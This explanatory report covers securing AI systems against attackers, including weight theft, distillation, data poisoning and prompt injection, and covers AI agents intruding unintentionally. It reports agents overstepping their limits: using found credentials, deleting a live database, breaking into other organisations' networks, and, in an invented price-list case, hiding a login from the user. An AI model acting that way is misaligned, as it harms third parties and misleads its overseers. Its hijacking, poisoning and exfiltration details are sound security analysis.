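# Securing AI systems against cyberattack, and preventing and answering for unintended attacks by AI agents

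## What must the operator of an AI system protect, and whom?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software built around a model, a program that has learned from examples how to produce text, images or computer code. Whoever runs the system is its operator. The operator has to protect its own property and its customers' data from intruders, who may break into the system to copy the model, tamper with it or turn it against its owner. The operator also has to protect people with whom it has no dealings, because the system may break into their computers without anyone telling it to. Break-ins by AI systems became a public matter in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, acknowledged that their systems had entered other organisations' networks without permission (Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*).

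### Models, weights and agents

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with incoming text. The developer trains the model by running enormous quantities of text through the program and adjusting the weights a little each time to improve the output. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and a thief who copies those files can run the model on other machines without the developer's filters, account checks and monitoring.

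To run a model, an operator loads its weights onto servers, often rented ones in a data centre, and connects them to other software. Requests come in through a website or a programming interface, and filters screen them. Databases hold customers' conversations, logs record what the system did, and credentials such as passwords, keys and digital tokens give access to other services. Training data and source code are stored on other machines. An intruder might want any of these. Theft of the weights harms the developer, a leak of conversations harms customers, and corrupted training data can spoil the model for everybody who uses it.

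A chatbot returns text, which it builds by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, and somebody has to read that text and act on it before anything else happens. An agent can take actions itself. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", software that equips the model with tools. The tools might be a web browser, an e-mail account or a program for running code. The model receives a goal and writes a first step, such as a request to open a web page. The scaffolding opens the page and adds its contents to the model's input, and the model writes the next step. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the scaffolding stops it. Nobody specifies the steps in advance. In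 Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, attributes much of what looks like autonomy to agents filling gaps that people leave in their instructions.

An administrator sets ordinary software's permissions as yes-or-no rules, such as whether an account may read a folder. An agent gets much of its scope, the systems and actions that its task allows, from a sentence in everyday language. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, stress the resulting gap between what an agent can do and what it is permitted to do. For example, an agent may be technically able to delete a file without having permission to do so.

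An Australian case shows the gap on a small scale. A man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking system had no safeguard against one user cancelling another's reservation, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), and the agent removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's agency for signals intelligence and cyber security, noted that the man had not explicitly approved that step and that the agent could not reverse it. The agent lacked two different permissions. The user sets the scope of the agent's task, but only a system's owner or the law can authorise the agent to enter or use that system. If the man had told his agent to remove somebody from the list, the step would have been within scope but still not authorised by the gym.

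### Attacks on the system and attacks by it

The NIST notice lists several sources of risk that are specific to agents. Attackers may feed a model hostile material during training or use. Someone may have built a backdoor into it. A model that nobody has tampered with may also behave in ways that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an example of this last risk. An agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they require a restart. Engineers call this specification gaming, which means that the agent meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the goal's purpose.

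The two problems overlap but need different defences. Encrypting the weights and vetting staff will not keep an agent out of someone else's server, and confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed computing environment, will not stop a bribed employee from copying the weights.

Securing an AI agent and preventing attacks by it overlap, for example, when an attacker hijacks the agent and uses it to harm others. A model generally receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on, such as a web page or an e-mail, as a single input, with no clear separation between them. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in the material, a technique known as prompt injection. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post of January 2025, describes tests in which staff used this technique to hijack an agent. They frequently got it to download and run a program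 from an untrusted address, send a user's files in bulk to an unknown recipient, and e-mail a personalised message with a suspect link to everyone the user was due to meet. The model dates from October 2024, so the success rates are out of date. The e-mail test is still relevant because the people who receive the link may never have dealt with the agent or its operator.

The more access an agent has, the more an attacker gains by hijacking it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors imagine a company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments, while the logs record these actions as the trusted agent's normal work. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy.

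Broad access can also harm the operator when there is no attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent at the company PocketOS hit a credential mismatch, found a token with far wider powers in an unrelated file, and deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The hosting provider restored the data from its own backups. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compare this with two similar cases and observe that each time the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data survived because of a layer the agent could not reach. An agent that finds a stray credential and uses it inside its operator's network is doing the same thing as an intruding agent in someone else's system.

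Deliberate misuse is a separate subject, and NIST's notice also leaves out misuse for cyberattacks. A criminal who orders an agent to break into a bank is using it as a tool. Alston & Bird's legal advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) treats this as the easy case, since the intent is plainly the human's. Misuse is distinguished by where the order came from, because the act itself may look identical in other cases. Suppose an agent logs in to a company's server with a password that nobody gave it. This is misuse if the user asked for the break-in, hijacking if an attacker planted the request in a page the agent read, and an unintended intrusion if the user wanted an ordinary task done and nobody asked for the login.

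Alston & Bird describe a case that falls between a user ordering a hack and an agent acting in a way nobody could have anticipated. In this case, a user gives a broad goal to an agent with known hacking abilities. If the agent then breaks into a system, the intrusion is unintended because no human ordered it, but the user can hardly claim to be as surprised as someone who set narrow limits.

The press often calls intruding agents "rogue", a word that is easily misunderstood. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it in Scientific American in the sense of behaviour far from what the developer intended, rather than a model developing malicious goals of its own. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, prefer "overeagerness", meaning that the agent pursues the user's goal but takes steps, sometimes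 reckless ones, that no reasonable user would expect. They contrast this with sabotage, in which a model works towards some other goal.

### The parties and their duties

A deployer is a business or person that uses a developer's model for its own tasks. The user is whoever gives the agent a particular task, often one of the deployer's employees or customers. The operator is whichever party is running the system at the time, so different parties can hold the role. OpenAI was both developer and operator when its agents, during an internal test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outside tester, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, is the operator while it runs a developer's model in its own trials.

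Third parties are people or organisations, other than the operator and its customers, whose systems are affected. They may be companies or public bodies. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into files on an Australian government portal. Other people besides the system's owner usually have something to lose too, like the stranger on the gym's waiting list. Weaknesses in third parties' own systems can also contribute to the harm. The gym's booking system let any user cancel any booking, and the Australian Signals Directorate used the occasion to remind online service providers to scan their software for weaknesses and to check properly who is making a request.

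The duties of these parties come from engineering good practice, regulation and liability. Good practice is advice, and an organisation that ignores it has not broken the law by that alone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend, for example, that developers give every agent its own identity and only the permissions its task needs, that operators deny agents any power to alter the logs, and that a human approve high-stakes steps. Under regulation, a legislature sets in advance the security a company must have, and a regulator can act against a company that falls short even if no intrusion has occurred. Liability arises after harm, when a prosecutor or an injured party asks a court to hold somebody answerable. The court examines what the defendant did and, often, what it knew. Good practice can also affect liability, since a judge deciding what a careful operator would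 have done may well turn to the engineers' advice.

### An invented case: the price list

A firm that sells kitchen equipment runs an agent on a developer's model. An employee asks the agent to collect rivals' and suppliers' current public prices for two hundred products in a spreadsheet. The agent has a browser and unrestricted access to the internet, and it finds most of the prices within minutes. But one wholesaler has moved its price list behind a login page for registered customers. The agent searches for the missing product codes elsewhere and finds a public code repository, a website where programmers share their work. A contractor of the wholesaler once left a file there containing a working username and password. The agent logs in with them and copies the price list, along with the discounts that the wholesaler gives to other named customers. It returns a complete spreadsheet that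 cites the wholesaler's website as a source and doesn't mention the login.

The case is invented, but in October 2026 India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, announced that AI developers had disclosed similar intrusions. According to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, the developers' models had reached Indian organisations' business records while carrying out research and evaluations on the internet, using credentials exposed in application settings and public code repositories.

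What did each party do, what did it know, and what could it have prevented? Let the facts be these.

| Party | What it did | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee (user) | Asked for public prices | Nothing of the login page or the password | Told the agent to stop at any login page; asked how it got the wholesaler's prices |
| Firm (deployer and operator) | Gave the agent a browser and the open internet; set no rule on passwords | That the agent chooses its own steps | Listed the permitted sites; barred passwords that the firm had not issued; checked the logs |
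| Developer | Trained the model and sold access to it | From its own tests, that the model sometimes works around obstacles | Trained the model to stop and ask; warned deployers; watched for such logins |
| Outside tester | Tested the model's hacking skills before release, but not its conduct on office tasks | Its own results | Tested ordinary tasks that run into an obstacle |
| Wholesaler (third party) | Put the list behind a password | Nothing of the leak or the login | Required a second proof of identity; searched public code for its own passwords |
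| Contractor | Published the password by mistake | Nothing, until someone pointed it out | Kept passwords out of shared code |

The wholesaler's other customers, whose discounts are now in a competitor's spreadsheet, did nothing, knew nothing and could have prevented nothing.

Much depends on the column about knowledge, and therefore on how often agents use a password they happen to find. Experiments have found very different rates. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database and had small, freely available models work on it. Agents came across the password in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly after the database had refused a command. In a task designed to tempt them, the agents never found the password, but in 127 of 288 trials they tried unsuccessfully to guess an administrator's identity. Lim and Neo tested three much stronger coding models. Each had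 to submit some code, but its own credential was rejected and a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. The models took the colleague's credential in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions.

The lower figures are the better guide for a firm using a current commercial model, but they are not negligible. If a firm's agents were blocked a thousand times a year with a usable password within reach, it could expect them to use the password between ten and sixty times. Neither experiment quite matches the price list case, because the passwords belonged to the operator's own database or to a colleague, and an agent might treat a stranger's password differently.

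Overstepping in general is more common. Zhang and colleagues ran four recent models through 286 tasks, with nothing to block the forbidden action, and the agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers use "authorisation" to mean what the user has permitted, that is, scope, and they did not measure entry into other people's systems. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures of the job (23.5%), such as a missing price in a spreadsheet, than when a malicious text urged them to (17.6%). On this evidence, a developer in late 2026 has fair warning that an agent may do what the kitchen firm's agent did, but the firm has less warning unless the developer passes it on.

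Small changes to the facts would change the analysis. If the employee had written "get me the wholesaler's prices, whatever it takes", the request would come close to an order. If the firm's logs had recorded the same agent using a found password a month earlier, the firm could no longer claim that it was surprised. If the repository had contained a planted instruction for visiting agents to log in, the firm would be a victim of hijacking as well as the source of an intrusion. If the developer had been running the agent for its own research, it would face these questions alone, because there would be no separate deployer.

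It is also quite possible that nobody would ever ask them. In the cases that CERT-In described, none of the Indian organisations had noticed the access; the AI developers found it when they reviewed their own records. The wholesaler would see a valid username and password. The firm would receive a finished spreadsheet, and would learn of the login only if it kept logs independent of the agent's own account and somebody read them.

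## Who attacks AI systems, and what do they take or change?

Attackers want to take something from an AI system, change how it behaves, or use up or cut off its service. A single break-in can do more than one of these. In October 2026, intruders gained access to development machines at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. They copied customer data and ran their own program on the machines, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

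Criminals look for something to sell or hold to ransom. Competitors want the abilities of a better model without the cost of developing them, and states want the technology for their own economies and armed forces. Insiders (employees and contractors with legitimate access) may work for any of these or for themselves, and they can often copy what they want without breaking in. A developer's own agents can also be intruders. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI had outside advisers check what its models had done inside the company's network (OpenAI, 2026).

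### Stealing weights, methods and data

Attackers have stolen models from organisations other than the leading developers. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes a healthcare case in which attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model, then threatened to release them unless they were paid a ransom. Inc. Russia lists model weights among the material compromised at Fireworks AI, and UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) mentions partly built models. Fireworks offers openly published models, whose original weights are public, so the sensitive files were presumably versions that customers had adapted with their own data.

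No developer of a leading model has publicly reported the theft of its weights. In February 2026 Google wrote that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models (the most capable of their time) by "advanced persistent threat" actors, which are well-resourced groups, often working for states, that stay hidden in a network for long periods. The size of the weight files gives some protection, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) argues that a thief could shrink them.

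The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and an owner who does notice may keep quiet. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, drawing on The New York Times, describes how an intruder entered an internal forum in 2023 where OpenAI's staff discussed technical details of its models. OpenAI told its employees and board but did not tell the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the forum held no customer data. The news came out more than a year later.

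That intruder was also close to valuable knowledge about how to build and train models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that this knowledge is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Someone can pick up some of it from a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

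An attacker might therefore need only a microphone. On 30 September 2026, a recording device was found behind a television in an executive conference room at OpenAI, where staff discussed confidential technical and strategic matters. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a second was allegedly found five days later in an unattended bag. OpenAI says it used its own models to work out what the device was and who had planted it. Prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, and a court has ordered the engineer held in custody (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). The charge is unproven, and the material made public contains no allegation of a motive or of direction by a foreign government. OpenAI says that nobody took weights, source code or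 customer data. The device's contents were encrypted, and what it captured has not been made public so far.

In another insider case, a federal jury in January 2026 found Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential material and uploaded it to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). The pages covered technology for training large models, including chip designs and the software that lets thousands of chips work together, but Ding did not take a model. The case also shows how hard it can be to sort attackers into types, since Ding was an insider with ties to two Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors said Ding intended to benefit entities controlled by the Chinese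 government, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

Outsiders have mostly targeted source code. In May 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP offered nearly 450 code repositories of the French developer Mistral AI for $25,000. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) traces the theft to TanStack, a collection of free software libraries for building web applications. Attackers had hidden credential-stealing code in these libraries. They used it to compromise a Mistral developer's device, then reached the company's source code system and copied 5 gigabytes. They advertised the material as code for training, adapting and testing models. Mistral confirmed the break-in but said that the repositories were not central and its hosted services, user data and research environments were unaffected.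 Through the same libraries, the attackers compromised two OpenAI employees' machines and obtained credentials for some of OpenAI's repositories.

Suno, which makes a music generator, detected an intrusion in November 2025. A hacker had infected an employee's machine with a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and used it to get credentials for the company's code and cloud services. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* reports that the stolen data included code showing how Suno had collected songs and podcasts for training, and a customer list with hundreds of thousands of entries. Suno said the code was mostly out of date and decided that privacy law did not require it to notify customers individually. The breach became public in July 2026, after the hacker gave the data to the news site 404 Media.

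Customers' data often leaks through a supplier. In November 2025 an attacker copied the names, e-mail addresses and approximate locations of people who used OpenAI's programming interface. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* reports that the attacker took the data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI employed, and that Mixpanel discovered the intrusion. Uber had to tell almost 150,000 drivers that somebody had stolen personal data such as their addresses and licence numbers because of the October breach at Fireworks, an AI company that supplied Uber.

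### Copying a model by querying it

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. It sends the model a very large number of requests and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, so the dispute is over whether a competitor has permission to use it.

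In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the company named seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Some of the accused had secretly rerouted their own customers' requests to Claude. Mitchell reports that some campaigns against Google's models exceeded 100 million prompts.

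The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware. According to the advisory, the practice is hard to spot because the companies spread their requests over many providers, resellers and proxy services, so no single provider sees the whole pattern. Each request may also look like ordinary use. Protecting a model's weights does not stop customers from querying it.

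These counts of exchanges measure effort, but they do not show how much better the copying model became. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole. The practice is not limited to China. In February, Google described frequent extraction attempts by researchers and by private companies around the world.

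### Changing how a model behaves

To change what an ordinary program does, an attacker generally has to alter its code or exploit a mistake in it, and a reviewer can in principle find the faulty line. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and no reviewer can read through them and find the harmful part. This lets attackers plant examples in the training data, or text where the finished model will read it, which are routes that ordinary software hardly offers.

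Prompt injection most closely resembles SQL injection, an attack on ordinary software in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for something else, such as a name. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending their own command to the database separately from the user's text, so that the database never executes that text. Language models have no equally reliable defense because they receive instructions and data together.

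Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data. Developers gather much of that data from the public web, where anybody can publish. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so standard tests are likely to miss it. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Poisoning a large model therefore seemed impractical, because even a small percentage of its training text would be too many documents to plant.

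Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor the models they trained barely changed with model size. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it met a trigger. Some set-ups also varied the amount of clean text, and each was repeated three times, for a total of 72 models. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training text. An attacker who had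 to poison 0.1% of the text, a share used in earlier work, would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused, and its success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

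This evidence shows that size alone does not protect a model, but it is weaker evidence that somebody could poison a leading commercial model today. Such models go through a great deal of further training, and in one of the team's experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The attacker also has to get the documents past any filters the developer uses. There is no publicly known case of anyone successfully poisoning a leading model or stealing its weights, though both attacks are feared.

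By contrast, there are many measurements of prompt injection, because developers now publish them when they release a model. In a test run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers try repeatedly to hijack a model. They succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in 15 would have succeeded about 38% of the time. The lower measured rate suggests that some situations are far easier to exploit than others, and that repeated attempts mostly help in those.

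Whether an attack succeeds depends at least as much on the setting as on the model. In February 2026 attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 when it worked in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. VentureBeat reported these figures from the system card, the document Anthropic published with the model. The figures improved quickly after that. In May attackers hijacked a browser agent running on Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. By July the rate for browser agents on Opus 5 was zero across 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder.

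An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable, because a real attacker can keep inventing attacks that the testers didn't know and may need only one to succeed. Commenting on a trial in which 6,000 attempts failed, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that training has made injection attacks much harder but sees no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. He advises against deploying an agent where one successful injection could do irreversible damage. Schneier, a security expert, also sees great progress in specific cases but considers prevention impossible in the general case. A low success rate for attacks means fewer hijackings, but it does not limit what a hijacked agent can do.

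Attackers can also change an AI system's behaviour by tampering with the software around the model. Such tampering has a long history in ordinary software, and the altered TanStack libraries were a fairly conventional case, but AI tools give attackers new methods. Mitchell describes malware from TeamPCP, the group that offered Mistral's code for sale, that hid files in the project folders of coding assistants and used configuration files to get the assistants to run the attackers' scripts. Software packages can also carry prompt injections. TeamPCP put text in its malicious code's comments, which computers ignore when running the program, to make AI security scanners fail or skip their analysis. The Fireworks breach led to a more familiar kind of tampering, in which an attacker used credentials exposed in the breach to publish a malicious extension (an add-on program) in an attack on the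 coding company Cursor. Inc. Russia reports that Cursor found and blocked the last of this activity on 1 November.

### Stealing computing time and interrupting the service

Large models are expensive to run, which makes access to them worth stealing. Criminals obtain a company's credentials for an AI service, then use the service themselves or resell access, a practice Google's investigators call "LLMjacking". Greig reports that fraudulent charges in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and that some organisations ran up $1 million before they cut the thieves off. According to Techzine, the thieves in the first large campaign of this sort resold access at 40 to 60 percent below retail price.

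The credentials are often easy to find. Mitchell describes malware that searches coding assistants' configuration files, which may hold access keys in plain text. In one intrusion, the attacker used an exposed token to enter a company's cloud account, switched on AI services and requested a larger allowance of graphics chips, the hardware that runs AI models. The victim of such an attack may lose no data and first learn of the theft from its bill.

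Stolen computing power is also useful to spies. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group has been running AI models inside cloud environments it had already breached. This lets the group use its victims' computing power and avoid the monitoring that a commercial AI provider would apply to its requests.

An attacker who only wants to interrupt a service can flood it with requests until genuine users cannot get through. AI services are attractive targets because answering one request takes far more computation than delivering an ordinary web page. OpenAI attributed interruptions to ChatGPT in November 2023 to traffic that resembled such a flood. There is much less public information about deliberate outages than about thefts. Some interruptions follow from a theft. Notion, which makes software for notes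 and documents, disconnected its systems from Fireworks after learning of the breach on 2 November. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have reached customers' data. Notion also disabled a feature that depended on Fireworks while it investigated.

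## How well can model weights and the systems around them be defended?

A developer can probably protect its weights from most criminals with existing measures, but nobody has shown that a company can protect them from a powerful state that makes the theft a top priority. The usual scale for describing this difference comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024). The report lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could manage each, drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

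### RAND's attackers and security levels

The 38 routes fall into nine groups, including flaws in software, stolen passwords, dishonest staff and compromised suppliers. The largest group is physical access, with seven routes that range from planting a small device to a military takeover of the building. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, defending one server well helps little if an attacker can easily get into another that holds a copy of the weights.

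The experts rated how feasible each route was for five grades of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight routes got the lowest score for all attackers except states. RAND then drew up five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is a set of measures meant to stop the matching grade of attacker and all lower grades. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same grades in their 2026 report on research insights.

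| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Largest operation of that grade | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Encrypted weights, access logs, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, break-in tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Few copies, restricted interfaces, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
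| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody alone with the system, eight layers |

A layer of defense is independent if the security team expects it to hold even when every other layer has failed. Defending against a state takes more layers because a state may know of many software flaws that the software's makers have not discovered, and may use several in one operation.

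These levels are expert judgements, and RAND offers them as a rough guide, not a certification standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

The scale also applies only to weights that a developer keeps private, because guarding a copy cannot keep published weights secret. RAND recommends that developers weigh a model's risks before publishing its weights, since they cannot take them back. Guarding private models may also achieve little if rivals give away models that are nearly as good. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, argues that sabotage would then matter more than theft. Evenly matched competitors would have more reason to damage each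 other's training runs, and a developer that lost a few weeks at the wrong moment might never catch up. That scenario is speculative, but tampering is a problem for open models too. A company that runs one still has to keep its own copy unaltered and protect any private version that it has trained on customers' data.

### Fewer copies, fewer people, narrower interfaces

Every copy of the weights needs guarding, so a developer's first step is to keep fewer of them. At SL2, RAND recommends that developers remove weights from laptops, but Thiergart said in May 2025 that some researchers' laptops still held them. RAND's SL3 requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, for each new copy. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

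RAND also recommends that, at SL3, no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them under a limit on output. Everybody else would use the model much as a customer does. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access falls to the low tens of people, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

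Narrower interfaces, which limit the requests a program accepts, ease that conflict because they let researchers work with a model without being able to read the file that holds its weights. An interface that takes in and returns text does not hand over the weights, but someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling one that returns any single weight on request. RAND therefore suggests that security staff approve a short list of functions, including some for further training. Researchers who need more freedom could run any code on a machine that releases very little data, or work in a closed room with no outside connections and no devices carried in or out.

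Security starts to slow research at this point, because much of the popular software for debugging models or studying their internals reads the weights freely and would fail RAND's test. A developer would have to rewrite these tools or move the work into the closed room.

### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit. But chips need the weights unencrypted to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read and creates a decryption key that never leaves that area. Only code that the developer has checked and cryptographically signed can run there, and that code releases the model's answers but not the weights or the key.

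RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this technique, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps that remained in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends on a separate processor in the host machine, and chip makers do not promise that their hardware will withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to get data out. Developers can't fix these problems quickly, because chip makers take years to design new security features.

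### Insiders and suppliers

Restricting access doesn't remove the risk from people who still have it. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and rescreening every six months for those who work with the weights. It also recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code. At SL4, such changes must also wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who has taken over two employees' computers cannot propose a change and approve it overnight.

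Training colleagues to report odd behaviour should help, but probably in a minority of cases. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. Restricted interfaces and limits on outgoing data work even when nobody suspects the thief.

Suppliers need similar scrutiny, as the attacks through TanStack and Mixpanel showed. From SL3 upward, RAND expects any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. At SL4, only approved programs may run on machines with access to the weights. Popular machine-learning software would probably not be approved because it relies on so much third-party code, so a developer would have to secure it at great effort or write its own.

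### Limiting outgoing data

Weight files are much larger than the answers a model produces, so a developer can slow theft of the weights by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. If the only outgoing link carries one megabyte a second, copying one terabyte of weights takes about 11.6 days, during which somebody may notice the traffic and cut the link.

A thief can shorten that time considerably. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, but a version with 4 bits per weight still works fairly well and is a quarter of the size. Many large models also consist of parts that handle different inputs, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. The thief may also find several links, each with its own limit. The table compares the one-megabyte link with RAND's suggestion for SL4 that the total data leaving the protected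 machines in a year should be no more than about 5% of the size of the weights.

| What the thief copies | Amount | At 1 megabyte a second per link | At 5% of a terabyte a year in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1,000 gigabytes | 11.6 days | 20 years |
| All the weights, at 4 bits each | 250 gigabytes | 2.9 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the weights, at 4 bits each | 62.5 gigabytes | 17 hours | 15 months |
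| The same quarter, over ten links | 62.5 gigabytes | 1.7 hours | 15 months |

The last column does not change with the number of links because the limit applies to all of them combined. Brown and colleagues think a thief could compress the model further, which would shorten all the times in the table. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file.

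Slowing a theft to 11.6 days helps only if somebody is watching for it. According to RAND, most intrusions by well-resourced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A thief could also hide in ordinary traffic by using only a tenth of the link's capacity, which would stretch the theft to 116 days but might never set off an alarm. The stricter limit is meant to make the theft too slow to be worthwhile even if nobody notices it.

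How a limit is applied matters as much as its size. One of RAND's examples for SL3 gives each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month and allows at most 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than five years to take the 62.5 gigabytes in the table, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need about five weeks.

Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so RAND bans personal devices near the weights at SL4. At SL5, any storage device that leaves the isolated network must be too small to hold more than a hundredth of the model. Distillation also gets around network limits, since it needs only the model's answers.

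Some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. Whether a limit is practical depends largely on how much data has to pass through. One megabyte a second is well over 100,000 words of English text, which is ample for a research team but probably too little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Training one model across several data centres requires far more.

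### Building for the most capable states

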